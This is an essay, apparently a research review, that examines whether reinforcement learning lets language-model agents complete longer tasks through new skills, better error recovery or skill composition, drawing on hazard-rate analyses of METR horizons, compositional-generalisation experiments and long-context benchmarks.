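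Some indirect evidence suggests that RL on other tasks also helps. XLANG Lab found that o3, which OpenAI had trained with RL to reason, completed up to 23.0% of OSWorld-Verified tasks without training aimed specifically at computer use. GPT-4o, an earlier model without that reasoning training, completed about 5%. With o3 inside the agentic framework Agent S2.5, the score reached 56.0%. The two OpenAI models differ in more than RL, and the framework itself helps with planning and grounding. But if reasoning training did cause much of o3's lead, comparisons that count only RL on desktop tasks will underestimate what RL contributes.

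## Whether reinforcement learning only lowers the error per step

Many of the gains described so far may come only from RL training the model to make fewer errors at each step of a long task. The fifth premise of the argument from agents would then fail, because it requires the gain to be more than a lower error rate per step.

Suppose that a model gets each step right with probability p and that any mistake ruins the task. A task of n steps then succeeds with probability p^n, and the length at which the chance of success falls to s is

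H_s = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets each step right with probability 0.99 has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task. Raising that probability to 0.999 extends the length to 693 steps. On a 200-step task, the same improvement raises the success rate from 13% to 82%. Someone who saw only those two scores could easily conclude that the model had learned to do something new.

The same arithmetic weakens the evidence from repeated sampling. A model with p = 0.95 completes a 200-step task about once in 28,500 attempts, while a model with p = 0.995 completes it 37% of the time. So if RL only reduced the error rate per step from 5% to 0.5%, it would still move the task from far outside the effective support to well inside it, at any sampling budget researchers have used for agents. Even a convincing lead for the RL model at high k therefore doesn't settle whether the fifth premise is true.

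*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) points out that when per-step accuracy p is close to 1, the task length H that a model can complete with probability s = 0.5 is roughly 0.69/(1 − p) steps. Halving the error rate therefore roughly doubles the length of task the model can complete. A model whose single-step accuracy rises from 98% to 99% to 99.5% seems to be improving more slowly, but the length of task it can finish roughly doubles each time.

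The formula assumes that p stays the same throughout the task, that errors are independent, and that the model never recovers from an error. Sinha and colleagues use these assumptions only to derive it, and their experiments show that the first two are wrong for many models.

### Carrying out a plan that someone else supplies

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge, so that the model could fail only in execution. They give the model a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with a value between −99 and 99. On each turn the model gets a word, looks up its value, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. If the first two words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the correct replies are 88 and 57.

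The tests covered Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even for the best, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having every total correct so far fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would have taken 69 turns to fall below 50%.

The models' accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on, so their errors did not just accumulate at a steady rate. Carrying forward a wrong total doesn't explain the drop, because Sinha and colleagues count a turn as correct if the model adds the right value to its own previous total, even if that total was wrong. The models could look up values and add pairs of numbers almost perfectly when each skill was tested separately, but they had trouble doing both while keeping track of the total.

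To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues rewrote each model's earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy on turn 100. With no errors in the history, the smaller models still did worse than on turn 1, which suggests that a long context is a problem in itself. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect with an error-free history. But all the models, including the largest, did worse as the share of errors rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. It may happen because models are trained to continue text plausibly, and another mistake is a plausible continuation of a record full of mistakes.

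Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that RL, which had trained these models to reason, may have shifted them toward giving the right answer instead of the most likely continuation. However, the setup also deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, and the models' new reasoning did not refer back to their previous answers. Hiding older turns from a Gemma3 model that did not reason also helped, without any training. That works for a running total, where the only earlier answer the model needs is the last one. A coding agent can't ignore its earlier mistakes so easily, because it has to find and undo them.

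Reasoning also lengthened the tasks that models could do in a single turn. When Sinha and colleagues supplied many words at once and required 80% accuracy, DeepSeek-V3, which had to answer immediately, could add no more than six values. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with RL to reason, managed over 100, and GPT-5 managed 2,176. The comparison between the DeepSeek models doesn't isolate the effect of RL, because only R1 could write out its work.

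The experiment gives the deflationary argument some support. Larger models completed longer runs of correct steps even though turn 50 required no more knowledge or planning than turn 1, so a longer run need not involve a new skill. But the experiment also shows that a single value of p can't describe these models. Since the score allowed no self-correction, it can't show how much recovering from errors matters.

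### Ord's constant hazard rate

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same reasoning to METR's time horizons, which express the length of a task as the time it takes a skilled person. In his model, an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning that its chance of failing in the next minute of the task is the same however far it has got. If T₅₀ is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

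S(t) = 0.5^(t / T₅₀)

If the error rate per step is constant, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-day task has a 25% chance of finishing a two-day task. Under the same assumption, the 80% horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time, should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32, times the 50% horizon.

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in Kwa and colleagues' original study, the two horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough, given the noise in the data. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any subtask means failing the task, and that agents are not very good at recovering from mistakes.

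Claude Opus 4.5 fits Ord's constant-hazard model much less well. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR estimated its 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. With a constant hazard rate, the 80% horizon would be 93 minutes, and the success rate on 27-minute tasks would be 94% rather than 80%. Opus 4.5 therefore did worse on short tasks, relative to its record on long ones, than the model predicts. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* quotes METR's explanation that its success rate falls unusually slowly as tasks get longer.

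Both horizons come from the same fitted curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that METR fits this curve to each model's successes and failures, with one parameter for the 50% horizon and another, β, for the slope. With natural logarithms, the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is 4^(−1/β), so a ratio of 0.25 corresponds to β = 1 and a ratio of 0.09 to a β of about 0.58. The test therefore depends on how well METR could estimate β. METR had few long tasks to estimate it from, and suspected that the top of its range for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon, over 20 hours, was noise.

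The evidence from other models is also against a constant hazard rate, though. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull distribution,

S(t) = exp(−(λt)^k)

where λ sets the overall level of the hazard and k sets how it changes during the task. If k = 1, this is Ord's model. Hamilton found k below 1 for every AI model, which means that the longer an agent has survived, the less likely it is to fail in the next minute. For the leading models k was between 0.6 and 0.9, and for humans it was about 0.37. At k = 0.6, the predicted ratio of the two horizons drops from 0.32 to 0.15.

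This persuaded Ord to give up the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). But the same analysis gives the deflationary side some support, because newer models had lower values of λ and not clearly lower values of k. Lowering λ reduces the hazard by the same proportion at every point in a task, so progress across model generations looks something like a uniform reduction in error. Hamilton warns against reading too much into the lack of a trend in k, since the older models failed so early that there is little to fit. The Weibull curve also fits no better overall than METR's, and λ reflects every change between one model and the next, not just RL.

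### Tasks of the same length that differ in difficulty

The hazard rate can fall even if agents never recover from their errors, if some tasks are harder per minute than others. The agent tends to fail the harder tasks early, so the tasks still in progress later are mostly ones it was likely to finish from the start. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

A mixture of two kinds of task can reproduce the figures for Opus 4.5. Suppose the agent has a half-life of 18 hours on 60% of tasks and 30 minutes on the other 40%, with a constant hazard rate on each. Its overall success rate would be 80% on tasks of 27 minutes and 50% on tasks of 289 minutes. An agent with no ability to recover from errors could therefore produce a ratio of 0.09 between the two lengths.

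METR's tasks vary a lot in difficulty, even at the same length. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits a statistical model in which each task has its own difficulty as well as a length. It puts Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at about 21 minutes for a task of typical difficulty, but at 0.8 minutes for a task picked at random. Commenters who work with METR dispute that the gap is this large. They argue that METR's curve already reflects most of the variation, since it uses all tasks of a given length, and that errors in the human times flatten the curve further. One of them notes that only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks have times from people who did them.

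Varied difficulty is probably a large part of why the ratios are below 0.32. It doesn't explain as well why the ratio is 0.25 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but 0.09 for Opus 4.5, because the two models faced much the same tasks. Opus 4.5 may have improved a great deal on some kinds of task and little on others, or the difference may be noise. Ord expected the value of k for Opus 4.5 to be closer to the human one, and was puzzled when the estimate was similar to those for other agents. In any case, success rates on whole tasks can't show what happens after an agent makes a mistake.

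### Comparing single actions before and after RL

Zhu and colleagues, whose RL models led at every number of attempts when they had enough turns, examined individual actions to find out why. They took equal numbers of intermediate states from attempts by the starting model and the RL model, had each model propose 16 next actions from every state, and compared the average quality of those actions. This comparison requires a reliable score for single actions. For DeepCoder-MT, the programming task, the score was the share of tests the submitted program passed. For FrozenLake, the grid game, they calculated the exact value of each move, assuming perfect play afterwards.

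They then repeated the comparison, starting from states where something had just gone wrong. On FrozenLake, they made a random move that took the agent further from the goal. On DeepCoder-MT, they used a small model to alter the program so that it passed fewer tests. The table gives the results for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with GRPO.

| Measure | DeepCoder-MT | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|
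| States where the RL model's actions were better | 46.8% | 42.8% |
| The same, just after an injected error | 67.3% | 65.7% |
| Success when continuing from an error, starting model | 22.9% | 38.6% |
| Success when continuing from an error, RL model | 38.5% | 51.3% |

In the first row, the RL model's average action was slightly worse than the starting model's, so RL did not reduce error evenly. The RL model's advantage appeared after errors and late in the trajectory. On BFCL, where the errors were real failed tool calls from both models' attempts, the RL model fixed the call with its next action 41.4% of the time, compared with 27.2% for the starting model.

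The same pattern developed during training. On DeepCoder-MT, the reward for whole trajectories rose by 0.331, while the average score of single actions fell by 0.097. Zhu and colleagues measured the single-action score only on states from the starting model's attempts, which may have put the RL model at a disadvantage.

A lower score for single actions doesn't necessarily mean more mistakes. The RL model could submit up to ten programs per task, so it lost little by submitting a rough one early and reading the test results. On FrozenLake, the score discounts future success by 5% per move, but the training reward was the same for quick and slow routes, so some of the decline may come from taking slower routes. RL also doesn't inevitably cause a decline. When Zhu and colleagues varied the turn limit during training, single actions improved as well.

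They also measured how probable the RL model's actions were under the starting model. On Terminal-Bench, those actions had an average negative log-likelihood of 12.20 under the starting model, compared with 10.25 for the starting model's own actions. Going by their formula, which sums over the tokens in an action, a typical RL action is only about seven times less probable. Over 20 such actions, though, the whole sequence becomes about 8 × 10¹⁶ times less probable. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this is how RL can take an agent beyond the starting model's pass@k, even if the starting model could plausibly have taken each action.

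They also compared the probability of whole trajectories under the two models. Successful RL trajectories were more probable under the RL model by 228 natural-log units, compared with 26 for the starting model's successes. Differences in length did not explain the gap. These numbers are less impressive than they look, partly because text sampled from any model is on average more probable under that model than under another. The totals also include the reasoning before each action, so changes in wording affect them. More importantly, the probability of one exact trajectory can be far lower than the chance of success, as it can for a single edit.

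### Recovery as a skill or as a lower rate of fatal errors

These results count against the simplest version of the deflationary argument, in which every step gets a little more reliable. A more careful version survives. Let e be the chance of an error at each step and r the chance of recovering from it. Only unrecovered errors ruin the task, so

P(success over n steps) = (1 − e(1 − r))^n

If an agent makes errors on 10% of the steps in a 50-step task and recovers from half of them, it succeeds 8% of the time. If it recovers from 80% of them, it succeeds 36% of the time, and still 30% of the time if its error rate rises to 12%. Better recovery with slightly more errors would therefore produce the combination that Zhu and colleagues observed, worse single actions and better trajectories. The success rate is still p^n, but p is now the chance of avoiding a fatal error at each step.

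This defence makes p a much broader quantity. To recover from an error, a coding agent has to notice that a test result is wrong, work out which edit caused it, and repair the edit without breaking anything else. If all of that counts as "lowering the error per step", then so does almost any skill, and no experiment could show that RL had done anything more. The deflationary argument has definite content only if it means that the starting model could already recover and RL made it do so more often.

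That reading seems more likely for these two tasks. The starting model already recovered from 38.6% of the error states on FrozenLake, which RL raised by about a third, and from 22.9% on DeepCoder-MT, which RL raised by about two thirds. But these rates are averages over different errors. RL made an existing skill more reliable if the starting model could sometimes recover from every error, but it could have added a new skill if the model nearly always recovered from some kinds of error and never from others.

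Sampling the starting model many times from each error state would distinguish the two possibilities. Researchers could begin with 128 continuations per state and then, as for whole software tasks, run about 3,000 from the states where all of those failed. This takes much less compute than sampling whole tasks, because each continuation starts partway through. If the starting model sometimes recovered wherever the RL model usually did, RL would only have lowered the rate of fatal errors. If the starting model never recovered from some states where the RL model usually did, recovery from those errors would lie outside the starting model's effective support.

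For those states, the researchers should then tell the starting model that the last action was a mistake and, in a separate run, tell it what the mistake was. If the first hint is enough for it to recover, the starting model could already diagnose and repair the error but had failed to notice it. If it needs the second hint, RL had taught the model to diagnose the error. If it fails even with the second hint, while the RL model recovers without help, the starting model lacked a necessary part of the skill, and it would be hard to describe the effect of RL as only a lower rate of slips.

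## Whether long tasks are solved by combining pretrained skills

Even if RL gives an agent a new skill, such as diagnosing a failed test, a defender of the pretraining ceiling can argue that RL only combined skills the model already had. On this view, pretraining taught the model to read an error trace, search a repository and edit a function, and RL taught it to do these things in a useful order. Pretraining would still set the limit, because RL can't combine skills the model doesn't have.

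This argument tends to conflate having the component skills, being able to combine them, and completing the whole task by chance. A model may read traces, search and edit correctly whenever asked, but fail to use the result of one step in the next. If it can sometimes combine these skills, it may complete the task once in ten attempts or once in a million, and the rate matters because RL needs a success to reinforce. These cases are hard to tell apart in real agents because nobody knows exactly what the model learned in pretraining. Researchers have therefore built artificial tasks in which they control what the model learns before RL.

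### Joining functions that a model learned separately

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, wrote 25 functions that transform strings and gave them uninformative names such as func_16. They showed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the code of each function, collected the model's correct answers, and fine-tuned it on those answers with the code removed. From then on, the model had to remember what each function did. A Level 2 problem nests two functions, as in func_2(func_16(x)), a Level 3 problem nests three, and so on.

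They then applied GRPO, rewarding only the correct final string. This RL training used some of the functions and the tests used the others, so the model had learned each test function individually but had never practised combining them.

RL on single functions brought accuracy on them to about 90%. If combining functions added no difficulty, the model would then have solved about 81% of Level 2 problems, which nest two functions, but its accuracy on them stayed below 25%. RL on Level 2 problems raised that to 64%. It also raised accuracy on deeper nesting that the model had not been trained on, from 5% to about 30% at Level 3 and from 1% to 15% at Level 4. This generalisation was far from complete, since a model that got each function right 80% of the time would score 64% at Level 2, 51% at Level 3 and 41% at Level 4.

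Fine-tuning on correct answers to the same Level 2 problems did much worse, reaching 15% at Level 2 and never more than 2.6% at Level 3. Yuan and colleagues conclude that RL is a key ingredient, but the comparison doesn't show that fine-tuning on good demonstrations would have failed. The baseline imitated the model's own correct answers, whereas the SFT that developers use for agents usually imitates a stronger model. GRPO also learned from wrong answers, which the baseline discarded.

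The experiment may also explain the curves that Yue and colleagues found in mathematics. In the experiment, the RL model's advantage on easy levels shrank as the number of attempts grew, but RL raised pass@k substantially on levels where the starting model almost never succeeded. The average score on a benchmark would hide that gain if the starting model could already solve most of the problems.

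What the model learned from RL also carried over from strings to Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. It raised accuracy on Level 3 to 35%, provided the model had already learned Countdown's basic skills. Llama had surely seen many nested function calls in pretraining, so the general idea of nesting was not new to it. RL may have taught it to apply that idea to functions it had to recall from memory.

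### Perfect parts and no successful attempts

Qu investigated when this works, using three small models and two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit and drops any carry. F turns 48213 into 82134, and G then turns that into 12134. Each problem required two to four operations, including both F and G.

Before RL, the models learned either F alone or both F and G by SFT. Some then trained on 100 or 300 worked examples that combined F and G. The table shows the percentage of 150 test problems solved within 64 attempts, before and after the same GRPO training. The results after RL are averages of three runs.

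| Training before RL | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F only, then 100 combined examples | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F only, then 300 combined examples | 3.3 → 37.6 | 2.0 → 24.2 | 9.3 → 55.1 |
| F and G | 0 → 0 | 0 → 50.0 | 0 → 0 |
| F and G, then 100 combined examples | 18.0 → 48.2 | 63.3 → 99.1 | 7.3 → 32.2 |
| F and G, then 300 combined examples | 89.3 → 100 | 98.7 → 99.8 | 53.3 → 97.1 |

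After learning F and G separately, all three models performed each operation almost perfectly but solved none of the test problems. Two of them still solved none after RL. Gemma improved, apparently because it already produced a few correct answers that GRPO could reinforce. The training logs show that before RL, Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each, which could be as few as one success in about 21,000 attempts.

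Knowing both parts still helped, because 100 combined examples were then enough to make RL work. Models that had learned only F needed 300.

Qu uses these two properties, knowing the parts and sometimes producing the whole, to define three regimes:

- **Amplification:** the model knows the parts and already solves the whole task sometimes. RL mainly raises the success rate on single attempts, with less to gain at large k.
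- **Composition-limited:** the model knows the parts but rarely or never solves the whole. RL can raise both pass@1 and pass@k, but only if some attempts succeed. Otherwise the model first needs worked examples, easier problems or partial credit.
- **Acquisition-limited:** the model lacks at least one part and doesn't solve the whole. It probably needs midtraining, SFT or distillation to supply the missing part.

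One row of the table doesn't fit this scheme. Models that learned F and then saw 300 combined examples scored about zero when asked to perform G alone, yet they used G correctly inside some complete solutions. So testing the parts separately can miss a skill that the model can use in context. Qu concedes that the experiments don't show that testing the parts predicts the outcome of RL any better than sampling the whole task. This is a problem for the argument that the parts set the limit. In these experiments, RL worked when complete solutions turned up during training and failed otherwise.

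### Why similar experiments disagree

Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, reach a more optimistic conclusion about RL. They gave a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model questions about invented people, such as what the business partner of a magazine's new chief editor does for a living. The editor's name is in the prompt, but the model has to remember her business partner and his job from training. The task combines reading new information with recalling facts learned in training.

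SFT on the combined task gave 90.3% accuracy when the chain of relations (editor, business partner, occupation) had appeared in training, but only 18.4% when the chain contained a relation that no training question had used. SFT on the two skills separately gave 35.2% and 24.1% on the same two kinds of question. RL on the combined task then produced large gains for the model that had learned the skills separately, but almost none for the model first trained on the combined task. Models trained on only one of the skills did not generalise well either.

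Cheng, Yin and colleagues describe RL as synthesising a new skill here. But the model with separate skills already answered about a quarter to a third of the combined questions before RL, so most of what they describe probably belongs in Qu's amplification regime. Their result is better evidence about which preparation lets RL generalise than about whether RL creates new skills.

In *OMEGA* (2025), RL on isolated mathematical skills often raised accuracy on those skills above 69%, but the gains did not reliably carry over to problems that needed two skills together. This matches what happened when Yuan and colleagues rewarded only single functions, though it seems to contradict their broader findings.

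*Select and Improve* (2026) is harder to reconcile, since its RL did reward combinations. The model had to solve chains of three to five algebra problems, using each answer in the next. RL helped considerably when SFT had included some two-part chains, but not at all when SFT had covered only the separate problems. The paper notes the tension with Yuan and colleagues. The results likely differ because Yuan and colleagues used two-function problems, which the model could sometimes solve, whereas chains of three to five parts may have produced no successes.

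In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, Ma and Anand (2026) found that SFT taught models to combine operations when writing programs, and that RL maintained this ability without extending it to greater depth. A handful of SFT examples was enough if no shortcut could solve them, while ten times as many examples with shortcuts had no effect. The RL result conflicts with the gains at Levels 3 and 4 that Yuan and colleagues report, which may be due to differences in the tasks.

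Midtraining can also prepare a model for RL. According to Qu, *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* found that spending part of a fixed compute budget on midtraining substantially improved generalisation after RL.

### Practising parts and practising wholes

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares RL on single operations with RL on sequences of operations, using data structures such as arrays and search trees. In a single-operation task, the model might have to insert 4 at position 2 of a list. In a combined task, it might have to perform an insertion, a deletion and another insertion, and be rewarded only if the final list is correct.

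Training on single operations improved those operations but did not reliably help with sequences, while training on sequences improved both. The difference was largest when the model had to work out several branches and merge their results. On these tasks, every model was almost perfect on the single operations, but the model trained on single operations soon fell to near-zero accuracy on the whole task as the problems got longer.

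The theory in the same paper gives two reasons. Let ε be the error rate on single operations, weighted as they appear in training. For a task of T steps, the chance of failure satisfies

P(failure) ≤ C_T · ε

C_T measures how much more often any given situation comes up in the whole task than in practice, added up over all the steps. If practice covers situations in the same proportions as the task, C_T equals T. With an error rate of 1% and 20 steps, the chance of failure is then at most 20%. If some situation makes up five times as large a share of the whole task as of practice, C_T rises to 100 and the bound reaches 100%, so it no longer guarantees anything. This can happen when the task requires merging several results, which practice on single operations may never include.

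In a small test on BFCL, practice with requests that need several tool calls transferred well to requests that need only one, but the reverse was not true. This test is closer to agent work, but it doesn't require the model to react to what a tool returns. Training on sequences helped only modestly on tasks that required skills the model had never practised, such as building search trees in several dimensions.

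How the parts fit together also affects what a model learns from RL. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, tracked the structure of Countdown solutions during RL. The model learned to use structures it had not seen, but mastered balanced expressions such as (8 − 3) × (4 + 2) before deeply nested ones. It remained unreliable on expressions with most of the operations on the right, such as 8 − (3 × (4 + 2)).

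### A planning task with many turns

Most of these problems tell the model which operations to use and in what order, which an agent has to work out for itself. *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning* (Men, Jin and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to agent work with a crafting game. The agent starts with some materials, including ones it doesn't need, and has to make a target item. On each turn it chooses materials to combine, and the environment returns a new item or nothing. The recipes are not in the prompt, so the agent must have learned them earlier.

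The researchers trained their models from random weights on synthetic data, so they know everything that pretraining contained. A model pretrained only on tasks of up to five steps solved 93.1% of such tasks within eight attempts. It solved 0.8% of tasks with six to eight steps, and none with nine or more. Pretraining had taught it to carry out single steps and short plans, but not to extend them to longer tasks.

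Adding a few longer examples helped a lot. With 5% of the middle-length examples added, the model solved 51.9% of middle-length tasks. Adding 5% of the long examples raised success on long tasks to 11.5%. Men and colleagues compare this with 0% for the model trained only on short tasks, but a model trained on all the short and middle-length examples already solved 2.7% of long tasks. The model trained with 5% of the long examples was also much worse at middle-length tasks than the one trained without any long examples, which suggests that results vary a good deal between training runs.

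These are pretraining results. For the RL experiments, Men and colleagues mixed good and bad ways of planning in the pretraining data. In the good examples, the plan works backwards from the target through the recipes, while in the bad ones it just picks materials from the inventory. They then applied GRPO to tasks of one length from one of the game's three settings. The table shows the percentage of single attempts that succeeded, averaged over all settings and task lengths.

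| Planning styles in pretraining | Before RL | GRPO on short tasks | GRPO on middle-length tasks | GRPO on long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 good | 79.3 | 79.4 | 79.0 | 79.2 |
| 4 good, 4 bad | 26.1 | 36.2 | 39.6 | 38.5 |
| 4 good, 8 bad | 15.2 | 22.6 | 14.9 | 13.6 |

RL did not improve the model trained only on good planning, but it did improve the model trained on an even mixture of good and bad planning, including on tasks longer than those used in RL. After GRPO on middle-length tasks, success on long tasks rose from 0.9% to 8.9%. Training on alchemy also improved results in farming and electronics, so the model had not just memorized alchemy solutions. When the mixture had twice as many bad planning styles as good ones, GRPO helped only when it used short tasks.

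The model may still have had the necessary parts despite that last failure. Men and colleagues also tried on-policy distillation, in which a teacher model gives feedback on every token of the student's own attempts. This raised success from 15.2% to about 34%, whichever task length they used. The final reward was evidently too weak a signal for GRPO to bring out this ability. However, when the teacher knew different recipes for the same items, distillation damaged the student's knowledge without fully teaching it the new recipes.

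Although RL raised pass@k on long tasks, Men and colleagues do not think it raised the model's ceiling. They argue that the starting model may already have learned correct solutions from pretraining but rarely produced them. This is plausible because they put good planning into the data themselves. But a model doesn't necessarily learn to produce a solution just because it is in the data. All three starting models had also seen examples of long-range planning, so running RL on the model that had seen only short tasks would test the ceiling more directly.

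### Knowing the moves and knowing chess

Someone who has just learned how the chess pieces move can make every move in any game ever played, so a beginner choosing legal moves at random could in principle play a brilliant game. But with about 30 legal moves per position, the chance of choosing one particular sequence of 40 moves is about one in 10⁵⁹. Years of practice teach a player which move to choose in which position, and nobody would say that the beginner already knew this and only became more reliable.

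So a skill can be new even if it consists of familiar actions. Every program is a sequence of familiar characters, and every desktop task is a sequence of clicks and key presses. A defender of the ceiling can answer that legal chess moves are the wrong parts to count. A strong player also recognises forks, weak pawns and won endgames, and if the beginner already knew those, learning to combine them would be a smaller step. This is a fair reply, but the parts then have to be specified before the experiment. Otherwise, any success can be explained afterwards by saying that the model already had the parts it needed.

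RL can produce strong chess play starting from only the legal moves. DeepMind's AlphaZero did this by playing against itself, without human games to imitate. Yuan and colleagues also note that RL systems trained from scratch learned new skills before anyone applied RL to language models. But self-play makes the first successes easy to find, since even two random players will sometimes produce a winner, whereas a coding agent can fail every attempt at a task.

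### When a combination counts as new

Some of the disagreement is about definitions. Yuan and colleagues define a new skill as a strategy that solves previously unsolvable problems by systematically combining existing abilities, so a successful combination counts as new. Men and colleagues are inclined to call a solution old if the pretraining data already contained it.

A more useful test is to tell the starting model which parts to use and in what order. If it succeeds, it could already combine them and lacked only the plan. If it fails, but after RL can combine parts it never practised together, RL has taught it something beyond the parts. The string-function results come close to showing this. Each problem gave the functions and their order, the starting model still failed most of the time, and RL improved its results on functions it had never combined. The crafting game results do not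 show this, because the starting model could already plan through the recipes and RL made it do so more often.

The evidence is less clear for real agents. Yu and colleagues' decisive-step test suggests that base models have some of the needed skills, but it can't show whether they could connect diagnosis and repair on their own. Agents also have to choose each step based on the result of the last one, and most of the controlled experiments leave this out.

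If combinations count as new, the claim that RL adds nothing new is wrong for at least the string functions. The claim that pretraining sets a limit by supplying the parts can survive, but it is much weaker. In the experiments by Yuan, Qu and Cheng, Yin and their colleagues, the models learned the crucial parts in fine-tuning after pretraining. A limit on parts also leaves room for many combinations, since 25 functions can form 390,625 different sequences of four. The more immediate obstacle in these experiments was getting the first few complete successes, and researchers could often overcome it with a few hundred examples or with easier problems.

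## Context length and context management as limits

In most of the experiments on combining skills, the whole problem fitted easily into the model's context, the text it can see at one time. On a long task, an agent may no longer be able to see what it did earlier, and it can only work from what is in its context. Developers usually fix the maximum length of that context, called the window, before RL begins. A defender of the ceiling could therefore argue that the window limits how long a task an agent can complete, whatever RL teaches it.

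Suppose each turn of a coding task adds 1,500 tokens of reasoning, commands and output. The history would overflow a 32,000-token window on turn 22 and a 256,000-token window on turn 171, and would reach 450,000 tokens after 300 turns. A million-token window would hold it all, but on turn 290 a test result from turn 10 would be 420,000 tokens back, among hundreds of similar results that are partly out of date. In a standard transformer, every token attends to all earlier ones, so a 450,000-token history also takes about 3,000 times as many comparisons as an 8,000-token one.

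### Extending the window before RL

Developers keep pretraining sequences short to save computation, so a base model has usually never been trained to connect two passages more than 8,000 tokens apart. Many models also can't interpret greater distances at first. They mark a token's position by rotating its internal vectors through angles proportional to that position, and going beyond the trained length produces rotations that didn't occur in training.

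One remedy, positional interpolation, squeezes the new positions into the old range. To extend the window from L to L′, it gives token m the rotation for position m·L/L′. When the window grows from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens, the last token gets the rotation that position 8,000 had in the original training. Neighbouring tokens are then only 1/32 as far apart as before, so the model needs more training to adjust. This training has to include long documents, because short ones would not train the model to use distant text.

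Singhal and colleagues compared three ways of extending a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model's context length beyond the 8,000 tokens used in pretraining. They scored each version on RULER, which tests whether a model can find and combine information in long inputs.

| Training after pretraining | 8K | 64K | 128K | 256K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-context stage at 1M tokens | 94.1 | 85.9 | 81.3 | 76.6 |
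| Midtraining at 256K | 92.3 | 81.9 | 76.1 | 62.2 |
| Midtraining at 256K, then long-context stage | 92.1 | 86.6 | 83.8 | 79.7 |

All three versions were trained only on next-token prediction, and all became less accurate as the input grew, though the order of the training stages changed how much accuracy they lost. The weight given to different predictions also matters. *Where Does Long-Context Supervision Actually Go?* (2026) gave more weight in continued pretraining to predictions with a lot of text before them, and kept the later fine-tuning the same. The gains were mostly on questions whose evidence lay far back in a long input.

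### Advertised and usable length

Advertised context windows have grown from 2,048 tokens for GPT-3 in 2020 to 1 million for Gemini 1.5 Pro in February 2024 and 2 million for Grok 4.20 in February 2026, according to *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026). But accuracy often drops long before the input reaches the advertised limit.

*LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) measures this for agents by making the same 15 tasks larger without changing the instructions. In one task, the agent collects exam dates from emails and a course website and enters them in a spreadsheet. The larger versions have more courses and messages. The table gives the success rate by the number of tokens the agent would have to read to see all the relevant material.

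| Model | Window | 8K | 32K | 128K | 256K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 200K | 96.0 | 84.0 | 34.0 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 400K | 72.0 | 60.0 | 38.7 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,050K | 64.0 | 40.0 | 21.3 | 17.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 130K | 78.7 | 61.3 | 10.7 | 6.7 |

The material in the largest version did not fit in the context window of either Opus 4.5 or DeepSeek-V3.2. Gemini 3 Flash's attempts at the 128K version averaged 101,000 tokens, about a tenth of its context window, but only a fifth of them succeeded.

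These scores exaggerate the effect of length, because a larger environment also means more work. If Opus 4.5 had handled every 8,000 tokens as reliably as in the smallest version, it would have succeeded on 0.96^16, or 52%, of the 128K attempts. It actually succeeded on 34.0%, so length may have hurt it, but having more chances to make mistakes could account for much of the drop. Some failures came from giving up early. In one attempt, the agent fetched the first 100 products in a shop that sold more than 200, found no match, and stopped.

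Jain and Velingker (2026), in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, had models search lists of random strings, all about 128,000 tokens long, for five consecutive strings in alphabetical order. With high reasoning effort, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 97% of the time and GPT-5.4 62%. When the researchers scattered eight near misses through the list, each sorted except for one swapped pair, no model scored above 2%. When they put the same near misses close to the target, Opus 4.6 scored 98% and GPT-5.4 70%. The same number of tokens can therefore be easy or nearly impossible to search, depending on how the material is arranged.

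Most of those failures happened because the model reached its limit of 16,000 output tokens. With 128,000 output tokens, GPT-5.4 solved 92% of the original task. An agent could also write a short program to check the list, which would make the length almost irrelevant.

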